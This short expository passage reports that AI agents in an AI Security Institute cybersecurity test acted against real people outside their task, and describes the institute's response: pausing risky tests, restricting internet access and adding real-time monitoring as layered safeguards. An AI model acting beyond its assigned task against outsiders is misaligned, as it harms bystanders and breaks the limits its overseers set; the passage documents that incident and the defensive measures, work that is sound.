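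In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming most of its work. The simple restriction on internet access still protects outsiders if the monitor misses something, and the monitor can catch misuse of the access the agents still need.
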